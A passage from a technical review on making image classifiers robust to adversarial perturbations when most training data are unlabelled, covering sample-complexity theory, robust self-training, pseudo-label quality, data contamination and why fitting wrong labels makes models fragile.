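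*Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, extends Uesato and colleagues' estimator and again closes the gap with on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled inputs. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, found a similar gap for models that learn a new task from examples in their prompt, without changing their parameters. To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, the model needs one example for clean prediction and on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ for robust prediction against an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget. All of Kumano's prompt examples have labels, so the result confirms that robustness takes more examples but doesn't show whether the extra ones need labels.

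### What the numbers mean

Suppose every coordinate of $\mu$ in the example is $+1$ or $-1$, so each coordinate has a signal of size 1 and noise of standard deviation 1,000. After averaging 100 labelled examples, each weight still has noise of standard deviation 100, and its sign is right only about 50.4% of the time. Clean error is still only about 16%, because the classifier combines weak evidence from ten billion coordinates.

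The average absolute weight is about 80, so a shift of 0.4 per coordinate changes the score by about 32 per coordinate, while the true signal contributes only 1. The attack therefore succeeds on practically every input. With 640,000 examples, the noise in each weight falls to 1.25 and the average absolute weight to 1.3. The attack then changes the score by about 0.52 per coordinate, which is too little to overcome the signal.

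The contrast is sharpest at 870 examples, where averaging gives a clean error of about 0.16% but no method can have an expected robust error noticeably below 50%.

The constants in the table are loose, however. If the example's values are put directly into the error formulas, averaging needs only about 140,000 labelled examples for a robust error of 0.1%. Self-training from 100 labels, with 16% of the pseudo-labels wrong, needs about 300,000 unlabelled inputs, roughly twice as many, rather than 46 million. The constant 288 is so large because the proof guarantees only that a sixth of the signal survives and uses a crude bound on the noise.

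The lower limit is also loose. Schmidt and colleagues derived it from an inequality that rules out success up to about 3,100 examples here, not just 870. That still leaves a range from 3,100 to 140,000 examples in which averaging fails and the theorem doesn't determine whether a better method would succeed.

Carmon and colleagues also prove their upper bounds only when $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$, which is 1,600 here, exceeds an unspecified constant. This is partly why the example needs ten billion coordinates. The lower bound also needs a large $d$ to be useful. Even in the most favourable case, with $n_0 = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula in the table gives a minimum of less than one example until $d$ reaches about 145,000. The theorem therefore proves no gap for inputs as small as CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values.

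The evidence that real images behave similarly is therefore experimental. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more labelled images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of the test images, as one would expect if it had too little data. Because every added image came with a label, these experiments can't show whether the networks lacked images or labels.

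### When the Gaussian model misleads

Schmidt and colleagues used a second model to show that the gap depends on the distribution of the data. In this model, every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the pattern for its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and it needs only one example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the data that networks needed for robustness on MNIST. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

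A more serious limitation is that the Gaussian model has the same amount of noise in every coordinate. The weights $\mu$ are then ideal for both clean and robust accuracy, so a learner who estimates them well enough becomes robust without adversarial training. Neither round of Carmon and colleagues' self-training in the model uses any. This doesn't work on real images, where self-training without adversarial training left their CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of zero.

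Kumano's analysis, which allows unequal noise, helps explain the difference. If coordinate $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, and the noise in different coordinates is independent, the best weights are proportional to

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's budget. Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.001. The best clean classifier gives them weights of 1 and 100, since the second feature is faint but very reliable. An attacker who moves the second feature by 0.2 changes the score by 20, while the average score is only 11. With $\tau = 1$ the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1, and the same move changes the score by only 0.02, against an average of about 0.51.

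Kumano proved that ordinary training can't find the best robust classifier in such cases, even with unlimited data. Unlabelled inputs may still replace labels, but the learner also has to train for robustness.

### Results for any distribution

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, one fixes a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and asks how many examples guarantee an error of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, whatever the distribution of the data. For clean error, this number depends mainly on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way using two labels. A class with a higher VC dimension needs more examples.

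Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, found that robust learning with unlabelled data involves two other measures, one for labels and one for inputs. $U(x)$ denotes the set of inputs that an attacker can reach from $x$.

The number of labels needed depends on $\mathrm{VC}_U$, the largest number of points for which, whatever labels one assigns, some classifier in the class gives each point $x$ its label and keeps that label throughout $U(x)$. It is never larger than the VC dimension and can be much smaller. For linear classifiers on $d$-dimensional inputs of length at most 1, the VC dimension is $d+1$. If the attacker can move each input by a distance of 0.1, $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is at most about 100 however large $d$ is, because the decision boundary must stay at least that far from every point, which limits the labelings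 a linear classifier can produce.

The total number of inputs depends on the robust shattering dimension, $\mathrm{RS}_U$. Each point $x_i$ that it counts has two possible originals, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$, either of which an attacker can turn into $x_i$. For every choice of one original per point, some classifier in the class must label each chosen $z_i^+$ positive and each chosen $z_i^-$ negative, and must keep those labels on every input the attacker can reach from them.

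In the following example, $\mathrm{RS}_U$ is at least 1,000 and $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is zero. There are 1,000 pairs of images. The first image in each pair is always positive and the second always negative, and every classifier in the class gets both right. An attacker can turn either image into the same ambiguous image. Only one image of each pair occurs in the data, and a robust classifier must give the ambiguous image the label of the one that occurs. The learner therefore has to find out, for most of the pairs, which image occurs. Unlabeled images are enough for this, because the learner already knows what label each one would have.

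If some classifier in the class has no robust error at all, Attias and colleagues' bounds are as follows, where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out logarithmic factors:

$$m_{\text{labelled}} = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}_U + \log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad m_{\text{labelled}} + m_{\text{unlabelled}} = \Omega\left(\frac{\mathrm{RS}_U + \log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The first is a number of labels that suffices if there are also enough unlabelled inputs, roughly as many as the labelled examples a fully supervised method would use. The second is a minimum for any method. Because $\mathrm{RS}_U$ can be arbitrarily larger than $\mathrm{VC}_U$, the saving in labels can be arbitrarily large. Ordinary PAC learning has no comparable gap between supervised and semi-supervised methods, so unlabelled data help with robustness in a way they don't help with clean accuracy.

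The guarantee is weaker when no classifier in the class is perfect, which is the realistic case. Let $\eta$ be the lowest robust error in the class. With a number of labels that depends on $\mathrm{VC}_U$, Attias and colleagues guarantee a robust error of at most $3\eta + \alpha$. To guarantee $\eta + \alpha$, a learner needs a number of labels that grows with $\mathrm{RS}_U$, as in supervised learning, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. The $3\eta + \alpha$ bound is about 6% when $\eta$ is 2%, which may be acceptable, but about 60% when $\eta$ is 20%, which is worse than always giving the same answer when the classes are balanced. Better methods might reduce the factor of 3, but Attias and colleagues proved that for some classes, a number of labels proportional to $\mathrm{VC}_U$ can't bring the error much below $1.5\eta$.

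Older papers also exaggerate how many examples supervised robust learning needs. For years the best known bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) avoids this by relaxing the goal slightly, comparing the learner with the best classifier for a somewhat larger perturbation budget. Its method trains a classifier to withstand the larger budget, then takes a majority vote over a small neighbourhood of each test input. The number of examples needed is linear in the VC dimension but also grows with $d$. The paper also gives a semi-supervised version, with bounds comparable to those of Attias and colleagues and a much simpler algorithm.

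In 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* replaced the exponential bound with one linear in the VC dimension, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* studied the case in which no classifier is perfect. Attias and colleagues' semi-supervised algorithm uses a supervised robust learner as one step, so a better learner also reduces the number of unlabelled inputs it needs. Semi-supervised learning saves fewer labels relative to a linear bound than to an exponential one, but the saving can still be large, as with the linear classifiers whose $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is 100.

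### What the first classifier has to get right

The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, but it must be accurate enough on clean inputs, and the theorems differ in how accurate.

In the Gaussian model, the classifier that produces the pseudo-labels only has to be clearly better than chance. If a share $e$ of its pseudo-labels is wrong, self-training needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many inputs as it would with correct labels. This factor is 1.2 when 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, 9 when a third are wrong, and 100 when 45% are wrong. At 50%, the pseudo-labels carry no information about the classes, and above 50% the final classifier swaps the two classes.

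The algorithm of Attias and colleagues requires much more accurate pseudo-labels. For a final robust error of $\alpha$, the first classifier may be wrong on at most $\alpha/3$ of clean inputs, so a target of 3% requires a clean error of at most 1%. To reach this accuracy with few labels, the algorithm treats a classifier as wrong wherever its answer changes within $U(x)$, which rules out many candidates before it uses any labels. A supervised robust learner then trains on the pseudo-labelled inputs.

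The error budget $\alpha$ is split into three equal parts. A classifier that is perfectly robust on the true labels disagrees with at most $\alpha/3$ of the pseudo-labels. The robust learner may do worse than that classifier by another $\alpha/3$, and measuring its error against the true labels instead of the pseudo-labels can add the last $\alpha/3$. The factor of 3 in the imperfect case arises in the same way. An error of $\eta$ is unavoidable, and the first classifier may have a clean error of about $\eta$, which counts twice: once when the learner is trained on the pseudo-labels and again when its error is measured against the true labels.

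The unlabelled inputs must also come from the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues considered a case in which only a fraction of them belong to either class and the rest are noise. If half are relevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant inputs as when all are relevant, and so four times as many inputs in total.

Even relevant inputs help only if they carry information about the labels. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) expresses this as a minimum supervision ratio, the smallest share of labelled examples for which its bound on robust error holds. The adversary in this paper shifts the whole data distribution within a limit, instead of each input separately. The ratio stays small when the inputs carry a lot of information about their labels and the class of models can capture the connection, but rises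 towards 1 without such a connection.

A learner can always lower the required ratio by being more pessimistic, that is, by assuming that unlabelled inputs have the labels that would make its loss largest. In the extreme case the ratio falls to zero, but the bound on robust error may then be too high to be useful. Najafi and colleagues' result therefore doesn't give a percentage of labels that is enough in every case.

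The Gaussian model's most optimistic assumption is that errors in the pseudo-labels come from random noise, so they are spread over the inputs in a way that averaging can remove. A real classifier may instead make systematic errors, and collecting more unlabelled inputs would then only add more of them.

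## Training a robust model when most data are unlabelled

Self-training alone makes a classifier robust in the Gaussian model, but on real photographs it has to be combined with adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues call this combination robust self-training, and newer methods for partly labelled data still build on it.

### Robust self-training

The method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the labeller, on the labelled examples.
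2. Use the labeller to predict a class for every unlabelled input, and keep the predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model on both sets of data with a robust loss.

The third step minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, \tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$$

where the first sum covers the $n$ labelled examples, the second covers the $m$ pseudo-labelled ones, and $w$ is the weight on unlabelled data. Carmon and colleagues used TRADES as the robust loss. The labeller gets no adversarial training, which would lower its clean accuracy.

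For CIFAR-10 they took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. Most of that collection shows none of the ten classes. They therefore trained a separate classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 images that it assigned most confidently to each real class. These were the results in 2019, under a PGD attack tuned against their own model:

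| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 50,000 labelled images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 more images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, the same images | 96.4% | 0% |

The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the TRADES model in the table has a slightly larger network. When Carmon and colleagues retrained TRADES on their own architecture and stopped training at the best point, it reached 54.1%. With the settings they used for self-training, it reached only 50.8% because of robust overfitting. The extra images prevented that overfitting, which is probably part of how they help.

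Stronger attacks lower all of these figures. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports 58.6% under AutoAttack with the 500,000 images and 49.2% without them. The second figure looks low, since Uesato and colleagues measured 52.58% for the published TRADES model under MultiTargeted, a strong attack. The gain from the extra images is therefore roughly six to nine points.

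Carmon and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, which a weak attack can't inflate. They used randomised smoothing, where the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. If the vote is clear enough, one can prove, with very high confidence, that no small perturbation would change the result. At a budget of 2/255, the unlabelled images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

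The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so it can be applied alone to the unlabelled images, without pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues tried this with the same architecture and got 56.5% robust accuracy, six points lower than with pseudo-labels. They suggest that accurate, fixed pseudo-labels give the model a direct signal, whereas a robustly trained model never becomes accurate enough to provide a good training signal for itself. In this experiment, most of the benefit of unlabelled data depended on accurate pseudo-labels, even though stability may not inherently require labels.

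### Removing the labels from SVHN

SVHN can be used to measure how missing labels affect robustness, whereas CIFAR-10 can't because nobody had labelled the 500,000 extra images used in that experiment. SVHN has a core training set of 73,000 house-number images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones, all labelled. Carmon and colleagues trained one model on the core set alone, one on both sets with the extra labels removed, and one on both sets with every label. The inputs, architecture and attack were the same for the last two, so comparing them gives one of the few proper measurements of a robustness gap.

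| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Certified accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core set only | 94.7% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
| Core set and pseudo-labelled extra set | 97.1% | 86.0% | 69.7% |
| Core set and extra set with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% | 70.0% |

The certified figures come from separate models trained with random noise. Replacing pseudo-labels with true labels added less than half a point in both columns, and no more than one point at any perturbation size. The pseudo-labels gave 96% of the improvement in robust accuracy that the true labels gave. The remaining gap seems to come from a difference in clean accuracy, since 88.6% of each model's correct answers stayed correct under attack.

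By contrast, in ordinary training on the same data, pseudo-labels gave only about a third of the improvement that true labels gave. The labeller, trained on the core set, had a clean accuracy of 96.6%. Adding the extra images raised this to 98.2% with true labels and 97.1% with pseudo-labels. A model that copies its labeller's answers can't become much more accurate than the labeller, but it can become much more stable, which is what the robust models lacked.

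The test was easy for pseudo-labels, however, because the labeller was trained on 73,000 true labels and got only 1.6% of the extra images wrong. Carmon and colleagues also had to use a fairly small perturbation budget, because at 8/255 training gave weak and inconsistent results, and the attack was still finding new errors after 1,000 steps.

### Fixed, changing and soft targets

Uesato and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, called unsupervised adversarial training. It comes in two versions, which differ in what the model should predict for a perturbed unlabelled image $x'$:

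$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x'), \qquad L_{\text{online}} = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\right)$$

In the fixed version, the target is a pseudo-label $\hat{y}$ from an ordinary labeller, as in robust self-training. In the online version, the target is the model's own current prediction for the unperturbed image. The hat on $\hat\theta$ means that training treats this prediction as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by shifting its prediction on the clean image to match the one on the perturbed image. Fixed targets worked clearly better on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, and the two versions did about equally well on SVHN. Adding the two losses worked best.

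With the combined loss, Uesato and colleagues ran label-removal tests that were harder than Carmon's. They kept only 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 1,000 SVHN labels, and compared the result with a model that had labels for all the same images:

| Data set | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With all labels | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabelled images | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
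| SVHN, 1,000 labels and 60,000 unlabelled images | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |

The values in the last column are slightly lower than the "over 95%" in the paper's abstract. The paper's more exact figures, 97.6% and 97.9%, are close to the ratio of the two robust accuracies, which includes the accuracy the model had without any unlabelled images. The robustness gap is still very small, at 1.4 and 1.8 points. But the attack used only 20 steps, and the validation set contained another 10,000 labelled images, more than the number of labelled images the model was allowed to train on.

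Najafi and colleagues avoid committing to one pseudo-label. For each unlabelled image, their method attacks the image once for every possible class and records the resulting loss $J(y)$. It then gives each class a weight

$$q(y) = \frac{e^{\lambda J(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda J(y')}}$$

and trains on all the classes in proportion to these weights. A negative $\lambda$ favours the classes that fit the model best, and a positive $\lambda$ makes the method pessimistic. Suppose there are three classes with losses of 0.5, 2 and 3. With $\lambda=-1$ the weights are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, so the method mostly accepts the model's guess but keeps some doubt. With $\lambda=+1$ they are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.69, and the model has to prepare for being wrong.

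Soft labels of this kind should do less damage than hard ones when the predicted class is uncertain, but attacking every class takes a lot of computation. With ten classes and a tenth of the images labelled, the method can take up to 9.1 times as much as its fully supervised counterpart. Najafi and colleagues also tried a faster version that considers only the few most likely classes, and to their surprise it often did better.

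In Najafi and colleagues' tests on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, their method was more robust than pseudo-labelling without adversarial training and a similar method using only the labelled data. Compared with virtual adversarial training, an older method that trains a model to give stable answers under small changes to unlabelled images, it was more robust on SVHN, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was about equally robust under one of two attacks and less robust under the other. These results are weaker evidence than the label-removal tests, and they don't show that soft labels work better than the fixed pseudo-labels of robust self-training.

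### When the labeller is poor

The labeller makes many more mistakes when few labels are available. Carmon and colleagues tested this by hiding all but a few thousand CIFAR-10 labels and keeping the total number of images the same. The table compares their results with others for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the figures come from PGD or similar attacks, so they are probably a few points too high.

| Labels | Unlabelled images | Method | Robust accuracy |
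|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500,000 from the web | Robust self-training | 62.5% |
| 8,000 | 542,000, mostly from the web | Robust self-training | Slightly above TRADES with 50,000 labels (55.4%) |
| 2,000 | 548,000, mostly from the web | Robust self-training | About 2 points below TRADES with 50,000 labels |
| 4,000 | 32,000 from CIFAR-10 | Unsupervised adversarial training | 54.1% |
| 4,000 | None | Best supervised method | 32.5% |

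Losing only about nine points relative to the first row is impressive, since 2,000 labels is 4% of the original number. However, as Carmon and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier that chose the web images was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Someone with only 2,000 labels would have a worse filter as well as a worse labeller.

Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of bad pseudo-labels more directly. They trained labellers on between 500 and 20,000 images, which gave error rates from 48% to 7%, and used each one to label the same 16,000 images. Robust accuracy hardly changed between error rates of 7% and 23%. Even at 48%, the final model's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of the best model trained without unlabelled images. When they flipped labels at random instead, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points even with half the labels wrong. In ordinary training,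 by contrast, each additional percentage point of labeller error lowered clean accuracy by about 0.78 points.

Their explanation is that the model mainly learns stability from the unlabelled images, and it can do so even when a label is wrong. This tolerance for wrong labels is limited, because a stable wrong answer still counts as an error. Every model in the experiment also had 4,000 correctly labelled images in its final training set, which must have limited the harm from wrong labels.

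### WSCAT

Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025) argue in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* that ordinary adversarial training has another weakness, which they call incomplete perturbation. In their example, a model can recognise a digit by its shape, colour or size, but only shape is a robust feature. If the attack used in training changes the colour but not the size, the model can keep relying on size, which a different attack could later exploit.

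Their method, WSCAT, therefore gives the attack a second aim. For each image $x$, it searches for the perturbed image that achieves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\right) + \beta\, \ell_{\text{con}}(x')$$

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(x') = -\frac{1}{|N_x|} \sum_{p \in N_x} \log \frac{e^{s(z', z_p)}}{\sum_{n} e^{s(z', z_n)}}$$

The first term is the usual TRADES attack on the model's output. In the second, $z'$ is the network's internal representation of the perturbed image, $s$ measures the similarity of two representations, and $N_x$ contains the images in the batch that the model currently puts in the same class as $x$. This term is large when the perturbed image's representation no longer resembles those of images in that class. Because it uses the model's current predictions instead of true labels, the attack works on both labelled and unlabelled images.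 Training then minimises the whole expression together with an ordinary loss on the clean images and their labels or pseudo-labels.

WSCAT also changes the labeller. Robust self-training trains the labeller on the labelled images alone, whereas WSCAT uses Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method that learns from the unlabelled images as well. Zhang and colleagues tested one share of labels on each data set. The last four columns of the table give robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

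| Data set and labels | Ordinary labeller's clean accuracy | Mean Teacher's clean accuracy | TRADES, labelled images only | Robust self-training | WSCAT, ordinary labeller | WSCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8% | 78.9% | 88.0% | 25.4% | 42.9% | 48.0% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 58.4% | 66.8% | 11.3% | 16.6% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet32-100, 8% | 37.5% | 45.5% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 7.3% |

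Much of WSCAT's improvement over robust self-training comes from its better labeller. On CIFAR-10, WSCAT leads by 9.3 points, but this lead shrinks by 4.2 points if it uses the ordinary labeller. The better labeller accounts for about 60% of the improvement on CIFAR-100 and about three quarters on ImageNet32-100, a set of small ImageNet pictures in 100 classes. A practitioner could get some of this benefit by using a better labeller in plain robust self-training. The table can't show how accuracy depends on the share of labels, because the data sets differ so much in difficulty.

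The new attack probably helps too. When Zhang and colleagues trained on only the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, without a labeller, their method reached 30.0% against 25.4% for TRADES. It is less clear that the attack helps for the reason they give. As evidence that the perturbation is "complete", they show that it changes the images' internal representations more than a TRADES attack does. But the second term of the attack is designed to push the representations apart, so this would be true even if the theory about colour and size were wrong.

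Testing only with PGD would have overstated WSCAT's advantage over robust self-training. On CIFAR-10, WSCAT leads by 12.4 points under PGD but by 9.3 under the stronger attack, because its accuracy falls more than that of robust self-training.

### Generated images and current results

The leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench now reach about 74% robust accuracy at 8/255. For comparison, Ghosh and colleagues report 58.6% for the 2019 approach under AutoAttack. Much of the later work replaces web photographs with images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. According to Ghosh and colleagues, an earlier method reached about 65% with 100 million generated images, and the best semi-supervised method on the leaderboard uses a few hundred million.

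The record-holding models also use much larger networks, so these gains don't come from the generated images alone. In Ghosh and colleagues' own experiments, which hold the architecture fixed, one million generated images gave 58.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as 500,000 photographs from the web. Generated images count as unlabelled data here because a labeller still has to assign their classes. They need no web search and no filter for irrelevant pictures, but generating 100 million small images would take about 16 days on one A100 graphics processor.

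Diffusion-generated images may be less useful when labels are scarce. One baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments adds them to supervised adversarial training. It did better than TRADES with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels (29.7% against 25.4%) but much worse with 10,000 CIFAR-100 labels (4.9% against 11.3%).

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether all these extra images are necessary. Their method, latent clustering, looks for the unlabelled images closest to the labeller's decision boundary. It takes the labeller's internal representation of each image, groups the representations into clusters with the k-means algorithm, and picks images that are almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres. It mixes these with images from farther away, because training only on borderline cases leads to overfitting. With the 500,000 web images for CIFAR-10, it gave these results:

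| Share of unlabelled images used | AutoAttack accuracy, random choice | AutoAttack accuracy, latent clustering | Training time with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | 52.9% | 14.8 hours |
| 10% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 14.8 hours |
| 20% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 14.8 hours |
| 100% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 28.5 hours |

Choosing images this way is clearly better than choosing at random, but the time saved comes mostly from stopping training sooner. Ghosh and colleagues trained on the selected images for 100 epochs and on the full set for 200, defining an epoch as 50,000 images for both. At 100 epochs, the full-data run had already reached 57.6%, about the same as the run on the 20% of images selected by clustering. With generated images, the selection had a somewhat larger lead at 100 epochs, 57.2% against 55.9%.

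They also tried the method on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 852 labelled images and a separate unlabelled collection. Robust accuracy was 53% with a random tenth of the unlabelled images, 56% with a selected tenth and 58% with all of them. The two classes are equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The test set has only about 170 images, so each figure has a standard error of nearly four points. These results are too close to chance and to each other to support a conclusion.

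Selecting borderline images could also backfire with an inaccurate labeller, which is most likely to mislabel those images. On SVHN, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no difference between using true labels and pseudo-labels for the selected images, but their labeller was very accurate.

### Unlabelled images that belong to no class

A labeller has to give every image one of the known classes, even if the image belongs to none of them. Carmon and colleagues measured the harm from such images by replacing part of their 500,000 images with random ones from the same web collection. When 80% of the images were relevant, the results were close to those with the original set, and at 50% there was still a noticeable gain. With no relevant images, adversarial training gained almost nothing but didn't get worse. The noise-based training used for certified accuracy was more sensitive, and lost accuracy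 when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant.

Uesato and colleagues got worse results from the same collection. Under the MultiTargeted attack, adding 200,000 web images raised their model's robust accuracy slightly, from 52.58% with TRADES to 53.35%. Adding 500,000 lowered it to 48.99%, and clean accuracy fell to 78.34%. They attribute the drop to the larger number of irrelevant images. Their filter used search keywords and the confidence of an ordinary ten-class classifier, which had not been trained to recognise images outside those classes. That may be why 500,000 images helped Carmon's model and hurt theirs, although the two groups' training methods also differed in other ways.

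More recently, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, contaminated the unlabelled data of several semi-supervised methods. They measured only clean accuracy, so their results are evidence about the labeller, not the final robust model. They gave each method 40 CIFAR-10 labels, four per class, and 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then added up to 50,000 images from elsewhere. FixMatch, one of the methods, trains on a pseudo-label only when the model is confident enough in it. FlexMatch adjusts this confidence threshold for each class.

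| Added images | FixMatch, clean accuracy | FlexMatch, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.5% | 69.4% |

The first row is encouraging for anyone with very few labels, because FlexMatch with 40 labels was about as accurate as the ordinary labeller that Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,000. FlexMatch's error rate of 21% is also within the range that hardly affected robust accuracy in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. However, robust self-training might not work equally well from 40 labels, because the final model would have almost no correctly labelled images to balance the labeller's mistakes.

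Images that resemble the real classes did the most harm, as one would expect, because a confidence threshold can reject a house number more easily than a photograph of a wolf. But very few of the added images passed the threshold, at only 2% to 3% of the rate for genuine CIFAR-10 images. Part of the harm may have come from training on fewer useful images, since the added images filled half of each unlabelled batch and the number of training steps stayed the same.

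Chen and colleagues warn that clean accuracy can hide contamination, and propose several measures to reveal it. The simplest is the class concentration index,

$$\mathrm{CCI} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar{p}_c \log (K \bar{p}_c)$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ across the unlabelled images and $K$ is the number of classes. It is zero if the model uses all classes equally. For FixMatch with house numbers, it rose from 0.14 to 0.55 while accuracy barely moved. This doesn't prove that the model itself had deteriorated, because the average includes the house numbers, and putting most of them in one class would raise the index. As a cheap check on the data it is still useful. If the real classes should be about equally common and the index is high, something is wrong with either the unlabelled images or the labeller.

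### Choosing a labeller, a weight and a filter

When labels are scarce, improving the labeller is the most useful place to put effort. The labeller should be a semi-supervised model, since it can learn from the same unlabelled images the robust model will use later, and training it takes far less computing time than adversarial training. When labels are plentiful, a better labeller adds little. On the extra SVHN images, for example, the labeller is already 98% right, so even perfect labels would hardly help.

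The weight $w$ should depend on how much one trusts the unlabelled data. Carmon and colleagues used $w=1$ on SVHN, where every image was relevant. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 by filling half of each batch with labelled images, so the 50,000 labelled images counted as much in total as the 500,000 unlabelled ones. The same split is riskier with 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, because training would use each labelled image more than eleven times as often as each unlabelled one, and the model could easily overfit to the labelled images. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the proportion of labelled images in each batch the same as in the whole data set.

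A relevance filter is useful for any data from the web, and it should include a "none of these" class. The irrelevant images needed to train that class are easy to find. Carmon and colleagues used a million random pictures whose search keywords didn't appear in CIFAR-10. It also makes sense to label a few hundred of the filtered images by hand before a large training run. With 400 images, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether 80% or 50% of the images are relevant. The same sample gives the labeller's error rate on the filtered images, which can differ a lot from its error rate on the test set.

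## Why fitting wrong labels makes a model fragile

Wrong pseudo-labels did surprisingly little harm in robust self-training, but wrong labels do more harm in ordinary training. A large network usually fits every training label exactly, which researchers call interpolation. If it still classifies new inputs well, theorists call this benign overfitting. But each wrong label the network memorises leaves a small region where it gives the wrong answer, and an attacker can push nearby inputs into that region.

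For example, suppose inputs fall evenly over a square with side length 1, and the correct label for all of them is "dog". A model trains on 10,000 inputs, 500 of which are wrongly labelled "cat". It fits these labels by predicting "cat" inside a disc of radius 0.002 around each mislabelled point. The 500 discs cover about 0.6% of the square, so clean accuracy is above 99%. But an attacker who can move any input by 0.03 can push about 80% of inputs into a disc, which reduces robust accuracy to about 20%. A random move would end in a disc about 0.6% of the time.

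More data can make the model more fragile. With 20,000 examples, the same noise rate and discs of half the area, clean error is still 0.6%, but robust error rises from 80% to about 96%.

### Errors close to every input

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) described this mechanism in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* while trying to explain why interpolation works. They studied methods that fit every training label and still approach the lowest possible clean error as the data grow. With such a method, every wrongly labelled example has a small "basin of attraction" in which the prediction is wrong. As examples accumulate, the basins' total share of the data shrinks towards zero, but the basins become more numerous and spread everywhere.

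Their theorem makes this precise for two classes, assuming every label has some chance of being wrong. For any distance, however small, it is almost certain that with enough training examples every possible input will lie within that distance of an error.

Belkin and colleagues prove this by covering the input space with a finite number of small balls. Given enough data, every ball is almost certain to contain or lie close to a wrongly labelled example, and the model reproduces the wrong label because it interpolates. Every input lies in one of the balls, so every input is close to an error. This matches the common observation that random noise rarely fools a network but PGD easily does.

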